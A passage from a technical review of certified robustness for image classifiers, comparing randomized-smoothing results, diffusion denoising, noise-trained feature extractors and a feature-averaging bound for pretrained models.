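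The comparison with earlier methods is less reliable. Fu and Wang label the columns of their results by noise strength, but their figures for Cohen and colleagues are the certified accuracies at radii of 0.5 and 1.0. If their own figures apply to a smaller radius, the comparison favours their method. Even so, removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification did better on ImageNet, at 71.1% and 54.3%. That method leaves both the extractor and the head unchanged, but it makes every vote much slower.

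Newer work still trains the extractor to handle noise. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) pretrains a network on noisy images, then fine-tunes the whole network separately for each noise level. Training a transformer for this task from random weights had been difficult.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) averages a large pretrained model's features over noisy copies of the picture, so it smooths the features instead of the answers. If each copy's features have length 1, an alteration δ can move the average by at most about 0.8‖δ‖/σ. Combined with the condition from Nern and colleagues, this bound gives a guarantee for any linear head. At σ = 0.5, an alteration of length 0.25 moves the averaged features by at most 0.4, so it cannot change the answer if the score gap divided by the difference in weights is larger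 than 0.4. A practitioner could train a new head on these averages without changing the extractor, but the extractor must still process noisy pictures, and in that study the added noise lowered accuracy.
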